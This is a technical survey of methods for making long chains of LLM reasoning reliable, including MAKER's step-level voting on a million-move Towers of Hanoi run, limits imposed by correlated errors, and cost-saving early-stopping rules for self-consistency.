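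Models recover from their own errors less often. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, counted reasoning chains that took a wrong path, corrected it and ended in the right answer. Standard models did this in under 1% of 4,800 attempts, at most 44 times per model, while each of four reasoning models did it more than 600 times. Adding a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", to standard models' failed chains corrected about 15% of them, without any hint about where the error was. When reasoning models raised doubts unprompted, about three out of four concerned a chain that was still correct.

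Correction changes the compounding formula. If a model notices and repairs a fraction *c* of its errors before they do any harm, the effective success rate per step becomes

*p_eff* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*

Repairing even some of the errors in a long chain can greatly improve its chance of success. For 100 steps at *p* = 0.99, repairing half the errors raises overall success from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine out of ten raises it to 90%.

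Those recoveries happened within one continuous chain, where the model could reread the problem and its earlier reasoning. Separate calls can remove that opportunity. Once the software has turned the second sub-question about *The Savage Frontier* into "When was Keith Parkinson born?", the prompt no longer mentions the book. The model can answer that question correctly, but nothing in the prompt indicates that the name is wrong.

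## What happens when every step is put to a vote?

Separate calls can hide an earlier mistake from the model, but they also give the software a chance to catch it by comparing several answers to a step before passing any of them on. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that did this at every step. It solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move.

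The puzzle is to move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. When researchers at Apple had leading models write out full solutions in 2025, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

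### One move per call

For each move, MAKER sends the same prompt to the model several times. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but none of the earlier history. Under the strategy, the model should move disk 1, the smallest, one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it. Otherwise, the model should make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.

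Two responses count as the same answer only if both the move and the position match exactly. The software keeps sampling responses until one answer leads every other by *k* votes, then puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move. With *k* = 3, an answer wins after three responses if they all match. If they split two to one, the leading answer needs at least two more votes.

Before counting votes, MAKER discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and draws a replacement. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging, and they do it because confused responses tend to show several symptoms at once. In one example, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three legal moves where the strategy allows only one, and went over the rules repeatedly until it reached the test's limit of 2,048 tokens.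 Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

### How large a lead does a million steps need?

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and one particular wrong answer with probability 1 − *p*. This is the worst case, because scattered errors are easier to outvote. If the right answer wins with *n* votes against it, it has *n* + *k* votes, and that sequence of votes has probability *p*^(*n*+*k*) (1 − *p*)^*n*. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*n* (1 − *p*)^(*n*+*k*). Whatever *n* is, the first is (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. It follows that

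P(one step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

and, for *s* steps with the same *p*,

P(all *s* steps are right) = [1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*]^(−*s*)

At *p* = 0.999, one call per move would produce about 1,050 mistakes over the 20-disk puzzle. With *k* = 2, the chance of a flawless run is about 35%. Raising *k* to 3 cuts the error rate per move by a factor of 999, from about one in a million to one in a billion, which raises the chance of a flawless run to about 99.9%.

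Long tasks therefore need only a slightly larger lead than short ones. If *t* is the desired chance of a flawless run, the smallest sufficient lead is

*k* = ⌈ ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) ⌉

which grows in proportion to ln *s*.

| Per-step success rate | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
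| 60% | 25 | 42 | 59 |

*Lead k needed for a 95% chance that every step is right.*

A step takes about *k* / (2*p* − 1) votes on average, so *s* steps take about *s* × *k* / (2*p* − 1) calls, which grows as *s* ln *s*. At *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the average is 3.006 votes per step, because the first three responses nearly always match. A plain majority vote among three responses would take about as many calls but would give a flawless run only 4% of the time, since two matching errors would be enough to decide the vote. At *p* = 0.6, a million-step task would need about 210 votes per step. The calls for one step can run at the same time, but the steps must run in order, so the elapsed time grows in proportion to *s*.

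### Why not vote on longer stretches?

With ordinary self-consistency, the model would write the whole solution many times and vote once. Here the answer is the full list of moves, so two answers match only if every move is the same.

Suppose each call produces a block of *m* moves. The block is entirely correct with probability *p*^*m*. Meyerson and colleagues assume that its strongest rival contains one particular mistake and has probability (1 − *p*)*p*^(*m*−1). The correct block is still *p* / (1 − *p*) times as likely as the rival, so the same lead makes a block as reliable as a single move. But most long responses contain some other mistake and match nothing. Only a share *p*^(*m*−1) of them are votes for either contender, and the total cost becomes

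cost ≈ *c* *s* *k* / [*p*^(*m*−1) (2*p* − 1)]

where *c* is the cost of generating one move. At *p* = 0.999 and the same *k*, blocks of 1,000 moves cost about 2.7 times as much as single moves. Blocks of 10,000 cost about 22,000 times as much, because only one response in 22,000 or so is useful. The formula also assumes that *p* stays constant within a block, although Sinha and colleagues found that models without trained reasoning become less accurate as they go on.

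### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated error rates for several models on a random sample of moves. Small models without trained reasoning did about as well as more advanced reasoning models, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, which had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models. For a 95% chance of success, the formula gave *k* = 3. They sampled the first response for each move at a temperature of 0 and the others at 0.1. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong in both runs.

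The full run went as the formula predicted. After the first three votes, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so those three votes used nearly all the computation. A simpler rule, accepting the first answer to reach three votes, would also have given a perfect solution.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds. The right move was to take disk 2 from the top of the third peg. In the sampled wrong responses, the model treated disk 14, at the bottom of that peg, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. One response then recorded disk 13 at the bottom of the peg, and another recorded it on top of disk 2. MAKER compares the move and the position together, so these counted as different answers. This split the wrong votes, which can only have helped the right answer. When Meyerson and colleagues later drew more responses, the right answer's lead kept growing.

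### How favourable was the test?

MAKER did not have to devise a strategy for solving the puzzle because every prompt supplied one. Cognizant, the company behind the project, calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan" in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), and leaves planning for later work. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to separate carrying out a plan from inventing one, and that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one.

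They also answer two objections to using the Tower of Hanoi. The first is that a short program can solve the puzzle, and they reply that they were measuring how long a model can continue without an error. The second is that many real tasks can survive a few mistakes, and they reply that some safety-critical systems can't. Both replies are reasonable defences of Hanoi as a test of execution, but neither gives a reason to expect the same result when the plan is unknown.

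A smaller experiment did include planning. GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into simpler ones, and further calls voted on the proposed splits and solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is evidence that voting can help choose how to split a problem, though the task was far shorter and has a standard method.

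Hanoi also makes answers unusually easy to compare, because each move has one correct result in a fixed notation. The filter for malformed responses used this notation to check content as well as format, rejecting any position in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice. MAKER therefore had a partial verifier designed for this puzzle in addition to the vote. The filter did not check disk order, so a position with disk 13 on top of disk 2 could pass.

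The errors were also spread unevenly across moves. If all moves had been equally difficult, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues accepted long responses and repaired faulty formatting. Red-flagging reduced it, which mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

The two test runs could not have ruled this out. Finding no shared errors in 10,000 moves is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or roughly 300 shared errors in the full puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and that even one such step can ruin a long task. They suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that one unlucky wording doesn't affect every vote.

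### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

The formula for the whole task assumes that every step has the same success rate. If step *i* has its own rate *p_i*, the chance of a flawless run is the product of 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p_i*) / *p_i*)^*k*) over all steps, so a single bad step can make a flawless run unlikely. For example, if a model always gets 167 of 168 steps right but has a 40% chance on the other, with one wrong answer taking the remaining 60%, the chance of a flawless run at *k* = 3 is 23%. The average success rate is 99.6%, which would make a flawless run almost certain if every step had that rate. Raising the required lead *k* to 10 reduces the chance to under 2%, because a larger lead makes the most common answer more likely to win, and on the bad step that answer is wrong.

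*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of *n* pieces swap places along a row in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt explained the strategy, each call made one move, and an answer needed a lead of three votes. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side but in 16% with 12, although that version takes only 168 moves. The model was almost never wrong on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate did not exceed 8% on any move.

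*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also suggests that Hanoi suits voting well. In its tests, models wrote out Hanoi moves from a supplied algorithm, with the disks labelled in random order to rule out memorised solutions. The decline in accuracy fitted a gradual build-up of small random errors, the kind a vote can remove.

Most of o4-mini's errors on the hardest Checkers moves occurred when a red piece joined a long row of red pieces. The model left one out and returned a board that was too short. A program that counted the pieces would reject such a board, just as MAKER's filter rejected positions with missing disks. Pushkin and Abbé's voting baseline had no filter, so their result is strong evidence against relying on votes alone but weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole. They say it is unclear how many systematic errors red-flagging would catch.

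The researchers' own remedy was to give the model slightly more context. If the first responses for a move disagree, the software has the model write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and takes a vote among these longer responses on the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 pieces a side from 16% to 56%, but used more than four times as many tokens.

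A model can be more likely to get a hard move right if it starts from an earlier move. On one move, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. So cutting a task into the smallest possible steps can make some of those steps harder.

Unanimous votes were sometimes wrong. With 17 pieces a side, all 17 of GPT-5.2's first responses agreed on a wrong move so often that almost no run would have succeeded. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of responses to 70 so that a dissenting one would trigger the longer check.

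### When is an intermediate answer safe to reuse?

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (October 2026) gives a more general condition. It considers a system that checks each intermediate result, keeps the first one to pass and tries again after a failure, up to a fixed number of attempts. Let α be the share of accepted results that are wrong, when everything before them is right. To guarantee a flawless run of *N* steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the check needs

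α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*N*)

For a 95% chance of getting all 100 steps right, no more than about one accepted result in 1,950 can be wrong. For the 20-disk puzzle, the limit is about one in 20 million. In the simple model of MAKER's vote with *p* = 0.999, about one accepted result in a million is wrong with a lead of two, which is too many for the puzzle, and about one in a billion is wrong with a lead of three.

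Retrying does not lower α. If one in a thousand accepted results is wrong, more attempts make it more likely that some result will pass, but one in a thousand of those that pass will still be wrong. Improving the accepted results requires either a better check, such as a larger lead in the vote, or a model that makes fewer errors. The condition is a worst-case guarantee, so a system that repairs mistakes later can succeed without meeting it.

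With a good enough check, repeated attempts can take little computing. The paper gives a hypothetical example with 100 steps, up to 12 attempts at each, a check that rejects half the attempts, and an α of 0.0002. The chance of a run without errors is above 95.6%, and the system needs fewer than 200 attempts on average, although it could need up to 1,200.

Each step's result must also contain everything the later steps need. In Hanoi, the position and the previous move are enough, but in the question about *The Savage Frontier*, the artist's name alone wasn't enough. Passing on the full reasoning keeps more information, but checking the answer doesn't verify the reasoning that comes with it.

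Little evidence exists yet on how much to pass from one step to the next. In the paper's experiment with pairs of mathematics problems, four DeepSeek models solved the second problem in 36.2% of cases with no information about the first, 57.2% when given its answer, and 58.3% when given its reasoning as well. But the second problem did not depend on the first, and the instructions differed between the prompts, so the 21-point gain from adding the answer can't be attributed to reusing a needed result.

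### Which real tasks come close?

A task suits step-level voting if somebody already knows the plan, each step has one right answer that software can compare, a short record carries all the necessary information, and the model gives the right answer more often than any other at every step. Many tasks that meet these conditions, such as the Tower of Hanoi, are better left to an ordinary program. Step-level voting would be most useful when each step requires reading ordinary language but ends in a fixed value, such as the total on an invoice.

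Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, tested voting at every step on invoices, customer-support tickets and contracts. Their company, Lyzr, reports that voting among up to 13 responses from several models cut the error rate per step from 5% to 3.4 in a million. That figure is hard to accept because they measured a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different model families, and with that correlation their own formula allows an error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 in a million. They also found that voting failed when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the models had. The votes were close enough to require extra responses on 8% of steps for invoices, 12% for tickets and 14% for contracts. Ticket votes were close partly because some routing decisions are subjective and may have no single right answer.

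Even when a question has a clear yes-or-no answer, different models can make the same mistakes. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models decided how prediction markets, where people bet on future events, should be settled. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have raised accuracy by about 9 points, but it raised it by only 1. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers larger groups of models that are each right 80% of the time, with error correlations typical of open-weight models from different families. It calculates that even with an unlimited number of voters, the error rate would still be between 21% and 90% of a single model's.

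Software development often comes with a clear plan. Exact voting rarely works on code, but a test suite can replace it. *DIANOIA* (2026) groups tasks by how they can be checked, and lists short programming problems and function calls among those that a program can verify completely. Many open-ended tasks have no outside check.

Agents, which are systems that choose their own actions and use tools, often go wrong in planning. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the first serious error in 95 failed runs, most of them attempts to answer questions by searching the web or writing code. In 42% of the runs, that error was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 26% it was an invented fact or result. These shares are approximate because an AI model identified the errors and no human checked its labels.

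In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop. Retrying from an earlier point would have repeated the fault, and voting on each later step would have carried out the wrong plan more reliably. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read that evidence could have caught the error in 74% of all 95 runs. Such a reviewer needs to see the run's history, which MAKER deliberately leaves out of each prompt.

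## How much computation do the methods use, and how can it be reduced?

Self-consistency mainly adds output tokens, and the software can request all the samples at once. Least-to-most prompting adds far fewer tokens, most of them input, but its calls have to run one after another.

### Tokens, time and price

Providers usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, give the price as

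cost = α_1 *n_I* + α_2 *n_O*

where *n_I* and *n_O* are the numbers of input and output tokens and α_1 and α_2 are their prices. Output tokens usually cost more, because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to generate its output one token at a time.

Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens and each chain of thought has 1,000. A vote over 40 samples then produces 40,000 output tokens. The prompt counts only once if one request can return all the samples, but 40 separate requests bring the input to 20,000 tokens.

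Suppose least-to-most prompting splits the same problem in a call that outputs 100 tokens, then answers four subproblems in 200 tokens each. Each answering prompt repeats the earlier answers, so the four prompts have 500, 700, 900 and 1,100 tokens. The decomposition call uses another 500 input tokens, so the total is 3,700 input tokens and 900 output tokens.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price | Time |
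|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 500 | 1,000 | 5,500 | 20 seconds |
| 40 samples in one request | 500 | 40,000 | 200,500 | 20 seconds |
| 40 samples, one after another | 20,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 | 800 seconds |
| Least-to-most, five calls in sequence | 3,700 | 900 | 8,200 | 18 seconds |

*Illustrative figures. The unit of price is one input token, and an output token costs five. The times assume 50 output tokens per second and ignore delays between calls.*

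The vote uses about 24 times as much computation as the decomposition here but takes about as long. In practice, a parallel vote finishes a little later than a single chain because the software has to wait for the longest of the 40 chains.

The input for least-to-most prompting grows quickly with the number of steps. For *k* answers of *a* tokens each and an original prompt of *P* tokens, the answering prompts contain *kP* + *a k*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens in total. The total is 3,200 tokens for the four answers above and 176,000 for 40 answers. MAKER avoided this growth by leaving the history out of each prompt.

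Prompt caching makes the repeated text cheaper. A model computes intermediate values for every token in a prompt and uses them to process later tokens. A provider can store those values and reuse them when another request begins with exactly the same text. In the example, the last three answering prompts begin with 500, 700 and 900 tokens that the model has already processed, so 2,100 of the 3,700 input tokens could come from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the total falls from 8,200 to 6,310. A difference between two prompts prevents reuse of everything after it, so the fixed examples should come first and the new question last.

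Caching helps a vote much less, because it doesn't reduce the output. Even with 40 separate requests, it would save at most 8% of the price in this example. Caching matters more when prompts are long. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 40-sample vote used about 36,500 input and output tokens combined per question on GSM8K, and about 253,000 on FinQA, whose questions come with financial text and tables.

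### When can sampling stop?

Many of the 40 samples are redundant. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) reports that if nine of the first ten samples give the same answer, the chance that this answer still leads after 40 is above 99%. The paper's method, Adaptive-Consistency, therefore checks the votes after every sample.

The check uses only the counts of the two leading answers, *v_1* and *v_2*. Let θ be the leader's true share of the probability that the two answers have between them. If every value of θ was equally likely before sampling, the probability that the leader really is the more common answer is

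P(θ > ½) = [(*v_1* + *v_2* + 1)! / (*v_1*! *v_2*!)] ∫ θ^(*v_1*) (1 − θ)^(*v_2*) dθ, with the integral running from ½ to 1

Sampling stops when this probability exceeds 95% or the number of samples reaches a limit, usually 40. Three matching answers give 93.8% and four give 96.9%, so the method needs at least four samples.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-High Cost*, use a simpler rule. Their method draws samples in windows of five, or eight for harder problems, and stops as soon as all the answers in one window match. If no window is unanimous, it takes an ordinary vote over all the samples.

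A third approach is the sequential probability ratio test, which statisticians developed in the 1940s and use to end clinical trials early. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the two leading answers. The test compares the hypothesis that both answers are equally likely with the hypothesis that the leader gets, say, 60% of their combined votes. Each vote for the leader multiplies the evidence ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Sampling stops when the ratio rises above an upper threshold, which confirms the leader, or falls below a lower one, which means there is no clear leader. With the conventional error rates of 5% and 10%, the thresholds are 18 and about 0.105.

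Suppose the model's answers to the bicycle problem are 25, 25, 40 and then 25 every time:

| Samples | Votes for 25 and 40 | Adaptive-Consistency | Windows of five | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3–1 | 81.3% | first window incomplete | 1.38 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 89.1% | not unanimous | 1.66 |
| 7 | 6–1 | 96.5%, stop | second window incomplete | 2.39 |
| 10 | 9–1 | | unanimous, stop | 4.13 |
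| 19 | 18–1 | | | 21.3, stop |

All three rules return 25, after 7, 10 and 19 samples. With a required lead of three votes, MAKER's rule would have stopped after 5 samples.

The ratio test is slow at its conventional settings, so Lee and colleagues changed them. They set the alternative hypothesis at 50.01% instead of 60%, which makes the test sensitive to much smaller leads. They also abandon the test on weak evidence when no answer is clearly ahead, because when OpenAI's o3-mini gave its most common answer less than half the time, that answer was usually wrong and finding it precisely had little value.

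They also object that Adaptive-Consistency checks the votes repeatedly without allowing for the extra chances of error. Suppose the two leading answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%. The less common answer will get all of the first four votes 4.1% of the time, and Adaptive-Consistency will then stop and choose it. Later checks add to that risk. By comparison, the less common answer has a 1.8% chance of getting every vote in a window of five, and a 0.2% chance in a window of eight.

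### What the rules save, and what they can't fix

Aggarwal and colleagues tested Adaptive-Consistency on 17 reasoning and coding benchmarks with three models. It needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a vote with a fixed number of samples, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. For code, they ran the programs and applied the stopping rule to the outputs for each test input. When both methods averaged 10 samples per question on GSM8K, Adaptive-Consistency was about 3 points more accurate because it used fewer samples on easy questions and more on hard ones.

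Early stopping saves the most computation when a model's answers are consistent, so it saves the least on the problems that are hardest for the model. Li and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was sampled in windows, it needed an average of 8 samples instead of 40 on GSM8K, and 42 instead of 64 on MATH, with the same accuracy as the full vote. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 needed 62 of the 64 samples on MATH, where the full vote was right 7.7% of the time.

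On the 2024 AIME, o3-mini at high reasoning effort scored 96.7% with a 40-sample vote. Using their test, Lee and colleagues matched that score with 84.5% fewer tokens, compared with 64.6% fewer for Adaptive-Consistency. On GPQA Diamond at low effort, the test saved 86.2% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.7%, or by about three questions.

Using fewer samples can take longer if they are drawn one at a time. At 20 seconds per chain, ten samples drawn one at a time take 200 seconds, whereas 40 drawn together take 20. Lee and colleagues reduce the delay by working out how many more matching answers would be enough to stop, and requesting that many at once. In the example above, Adaptive-Consistency could start with four samples and, after a 3–1 vote, request the three more it needs. It would still use seven samples, but in two rounds.

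A stopping rule saves samples but cannot correct the result when the model's most common answer is wrong. The 96.5% in the table is the probability that 25 is the more common output, not the probability that it is correct. Four identical wrong answers would have ended the sampling with 96.9% confidence. Aggarwal and colleagues expect their method to fail wherever self-consistency fails. Stopping early can occasionally return the right answer on such a problem if the correct but less common answer leads by chance at the start.

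### Sharing a budget between questions

A rule that decides when to stop sampling on each question can't fix the total number of samples in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) instead divides a fixed number of samples among a batch of questions. In its example, 16 samples are split among four questions, and four samples each are too few to get the two harder questions right. The method first draws two samples per question. The two easier questions each get matching answers and stop there, so the two harder ones get four more samples each, for a total of six. The votes on all four questions are then correct.

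*PETS* (2026) gives each new sample to the question on which it most increases the chance that the vote returns the model's most probable answer. *Seer Self-Consistency* (2025) sets the number of chains before generating any, so they can all run in parallel. The model first gives several quick answers without reasoning, and the software measures how spread out they are by their entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each answer's share. For *M* quick answers, the method uses one chain if the entropy is below a tenth of log *M*, half the maximum number if it is below a third of log *M*, and the maximum otherwise. With ten quick answers and a maximum of 40 chains, full agreement leads to one chain, a 9–1 split to 20, and a 7–2–1 split to 40. But if the model makes the same mistake in every quick answer, it gets only one chain in which to correct it.

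Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, explain why sharing samples among questions can help so much. With many samples, most of the remaining errors on questions whose most probable answer is correct come from those where two answers are almost tied. Under their assumptions about how common such questions are, halving the remaining error takes about four times as many samples per question. Twice as many would be enough if the answer probabilities were known and the samples were divided optimally. The optimal division gives no samples to the questions closest to a tie, because those samples reduce error more on other questions.

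Nobody knows those probabilities in advance, so their method, Blend-ASC, estimates confidence as the answers come in. It gives each new sample to one of the questions whose leading answer is least certain. It first ranks the questions by Adaptive-Consistency's test, which works well with few samples, then gradually shifts to a stricter test that works better with many. It also stops sampling any question that has received more than 16 times the average number of samples.

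Blend-ASC needed 6.8 times fewer samples on average to match the error of a 64-sample vote at a temperature of 0.8. Adaptive-Consistency, modified to share a budget in the same way, needed 5.9 times fewer, so most of the saving comes from adaptive sampling in general. At a temperature of 1.0, the two methods needed 3.1 and 2.6 times fewer samples. Feng and colleagues tested only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so their results measure only how quickly the method finds that answer.

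### How many samples does certainty take?

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, try to approximate a vote over infinitely many samples with as little computation as possible. Their stopping rule resembles Adaptive-Consistency but reserves some probability for answers that haven't appeared yet. With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, adaptive sampling needed an average of 3 samples to match the accuracy of a fixed 10, and about 10 to match a fixed 100.

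They also mixed models, which can change the answer the vote converges to. On the 2025 AIME, the infinite vote was right on 90.0% of the problems with GPT-OSS-20B, 73.0% with Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 93.3% with a weighted mixture. Mixing models can therefore correct a model's most common answer when it is wrong, though here the mixture solved only one more problem out of 30 than the better model.

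Averages like these hide the close questions. For a rule that sees only the final answers and may return a non-modal answer with probability at most δ, the average number of samples on a question is, for small δ, at least about

ln(1/δ) / [*p_1* ln(2*p_1*/(*p_1* + *p_2*)) + *p_2* ln(2*p_2*/(*p_1* + *p_2*))]

where *p_1* and *p_2* are the probabilities of the two leading answers. With δ = 5%, a question with probabilities of 90% and 5% takes six or seven samples. One with 40% and 30% takes about 420. A rule that stops at 40 samples can therefore have a low average and almost no loss of accuracy on a benchmark without being reliable on its closest questions.

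*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) showed how far extra information could lower this limit. When a model reaches the end of a chain on a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to every option. In one example, the probabilities were 26%, 43%, 21% and 10%. An ordinary vote uses only the option that the model then draws. Software that can read all four probabilities gets more information from each chain.

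The benefit depends on the probabilities at the end of each chain. If every chain ends with almost all the probability on one option, the probabilities add nothing to the answer and the limit stays the same. If every chain ends with the same spread of probabilities, the limit for close contests grows in proportion to 1/margin instead of 1/margin², and for the question with a 40–30 split it falls from about 420 samples to about 31.

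Their algorithm comes close to these limits when the required certainty is very high. On 90 multiple-choice questions, it used 46% to 96% fewer samples than an established rule that uses only the answers. But the researchers had flattened the model's final probabilities to bring the competing answers closer together. Without flattening, and with at most 128 samples, the algorithm identified the modal answer at 95% confidence in 90.8% of trials with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 89.3% for the best answer-only rule. The difference was much larger with Llama-3.2-1B, at 56.6% against 37.5%. The method requires a known list of possible answers and access to the model's probabilities.

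### One chain and one program

The rules so far compare chains from the same prompt. Saparkhan and colleagues argue that such chains often differ only in wording, so they pair each chain with a program. The model writes a chain of thought that ends in an answer and, separately, a short program that the software runs to compute the answer. If the two answers match, sampling stops after two samples. If they don't, the software keeps drawing chains and programs alternately until any chain's answer matches any program's, Adaptive-Consistency's test is satisfied, or it has drawn 40 samples in total.

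Pairing reasoning chains with programs is useful because the two tend to make different mistakes. A chain may contain an arithmetic error such as 53 − 35 = 8, which a computer would not make. A program may divide where it should take a remainder, which is less likely in a chain that works through the actual times on a bus timetable.

Across five benchmarks and five models, the first chain and the first program agreed in 78.6% of cases. The method used an average of 4.3 samples, compared with 7.2 for Adaptive-Consistency and 9.1 for windows of five. It used 9.8 times fewer tokens than a vote over 40 chains and had an accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 84.6% for the vote. Agreement between the first two chains was a worse signal for stopping, and using it lowered accuracy significantly. Running a program took less than half a second on average.

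When a chain and a program agreed, the answer was "safe" at least 99% of the time. Saparkhan and colleagues call an answer safe if it is correct or if the full set of samples would also have produced a wrong answer. Stopping early therefore rarely did harm, but the agreed answer may have been wrong more than 1% of the time. When both were wrong, they usually contained the same misreading of the question, which running the program can't reveal. One example was treating a recurring salary increase as a single one.

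The method also needs a model that can program. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 solved 35.6% of MATH problems with a chain of thought but only 19.2% with a program. After extra training in both formats, the model scored 49.8% when sampling stopped at the first agreement, compared with 51.4% for an ordinary vote over chains.

### Deciding whether to vote at all

For very small models, even the first few extra samples may not be worth drawing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, a study from November 2026, compared one greedy answer with a vote over five samples. They used Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each in a standard version and one compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. For each combination,

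accuracy of the vote = greedy accuracy + help rate − harm rate

The help rate is the share of problems on which the vote corrects a wrong greedy answer, and the harm rate is the share on which it replaces a correct one with a wrong one. The help rate ranged from 4% to 12.5% and the harm rate from 3% to 10.5%. Voting improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations. The exception was the compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, where the help rate was 4% and the harm rate 7%, so accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%.

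The researchers then built a gate, a small statistical model that decides for each prompt whether to vote. It uses the greedy answer's token probabilities and simple features of the text, such as its length. If the gate chooses not to vote, the greedy answer stands and the cost is one generation instead of five. With *N* samples in a vote and a share *q* of prompts going to one, the average cost is

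*C* = 1 + (*N* − 1)*q*

These figures count the greedy answer as one of the five votes. For the standard Gemma model, the best gate skipped the vote on 44.7% of prompts, which gives an average of 3.21 generations per prompt, 36% fewer than always voting. Across the four models, the best gates skipped the vote on 45% to 99% of prompts and saved 36% to 79% of the generations. The 99% came from the compressed Qwen model, where the gate had in effect learned to always skip the vote.

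The evidence that the gates save computation is stronger than the evidence that they preserve accuracy. The gates kept 98.1% to 98.8% of the vote's accuracy, but the lower ends of the confidence intervals were between 76% and 86%. The researchers also chose each gate's threshold on the same problems they used to report its results, and ran each model only once.

Yang and colleagues attribute the harm to cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong, but this may not explain all of it. In 80% to 90% of the harmful votes, the winning answer came from at most two of the five samples, and in 42% to 67% of them the correct answer was among the losing answers. Some of these results may be due to chance and would have been corrected by a larger vote, but Yang and colleagues did not test votes with more than five samples.

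### Comparing methods at equal cost

A method that uses 20 calls should beat one that uses a single call, and the extra calls may fully explain the difference. Wang, Jain and colleagues tested this explanation in 2024 by allowing self-consistency as much computation as more elaborate methods, up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. The benchmarks covered mathematics, everyday knowledge and questions that combine facts from several articles.

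In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Six copies and three rounds take 18 calls, so debate should be compared with a self-consistency vote over about 18 samples. Self-consistency was usually more accurate in this comparison, and its advantage grew when the researchers counted tokens instead of calls, because each copy in a debate also has to read the others' answers. The debate answers also became less varied with each round, which suggests that the copies were converging on shared mistakes.

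The result was similar for least-to-most prompting and plan-and-solve prompting. With GPT-3.5, a vote over ordinary chains was usually the most accurate method for a given number of tokens. An exception was HotpotQA, the benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several articles, where plan-and-solve prompting with voting did best. The ranking also depended on the model. On an arithmetic game, Tree of Thoughts, which explores and scores several partial solutions, did far better than voting when both used GPT-4 but worse when both used GPT-3.5.

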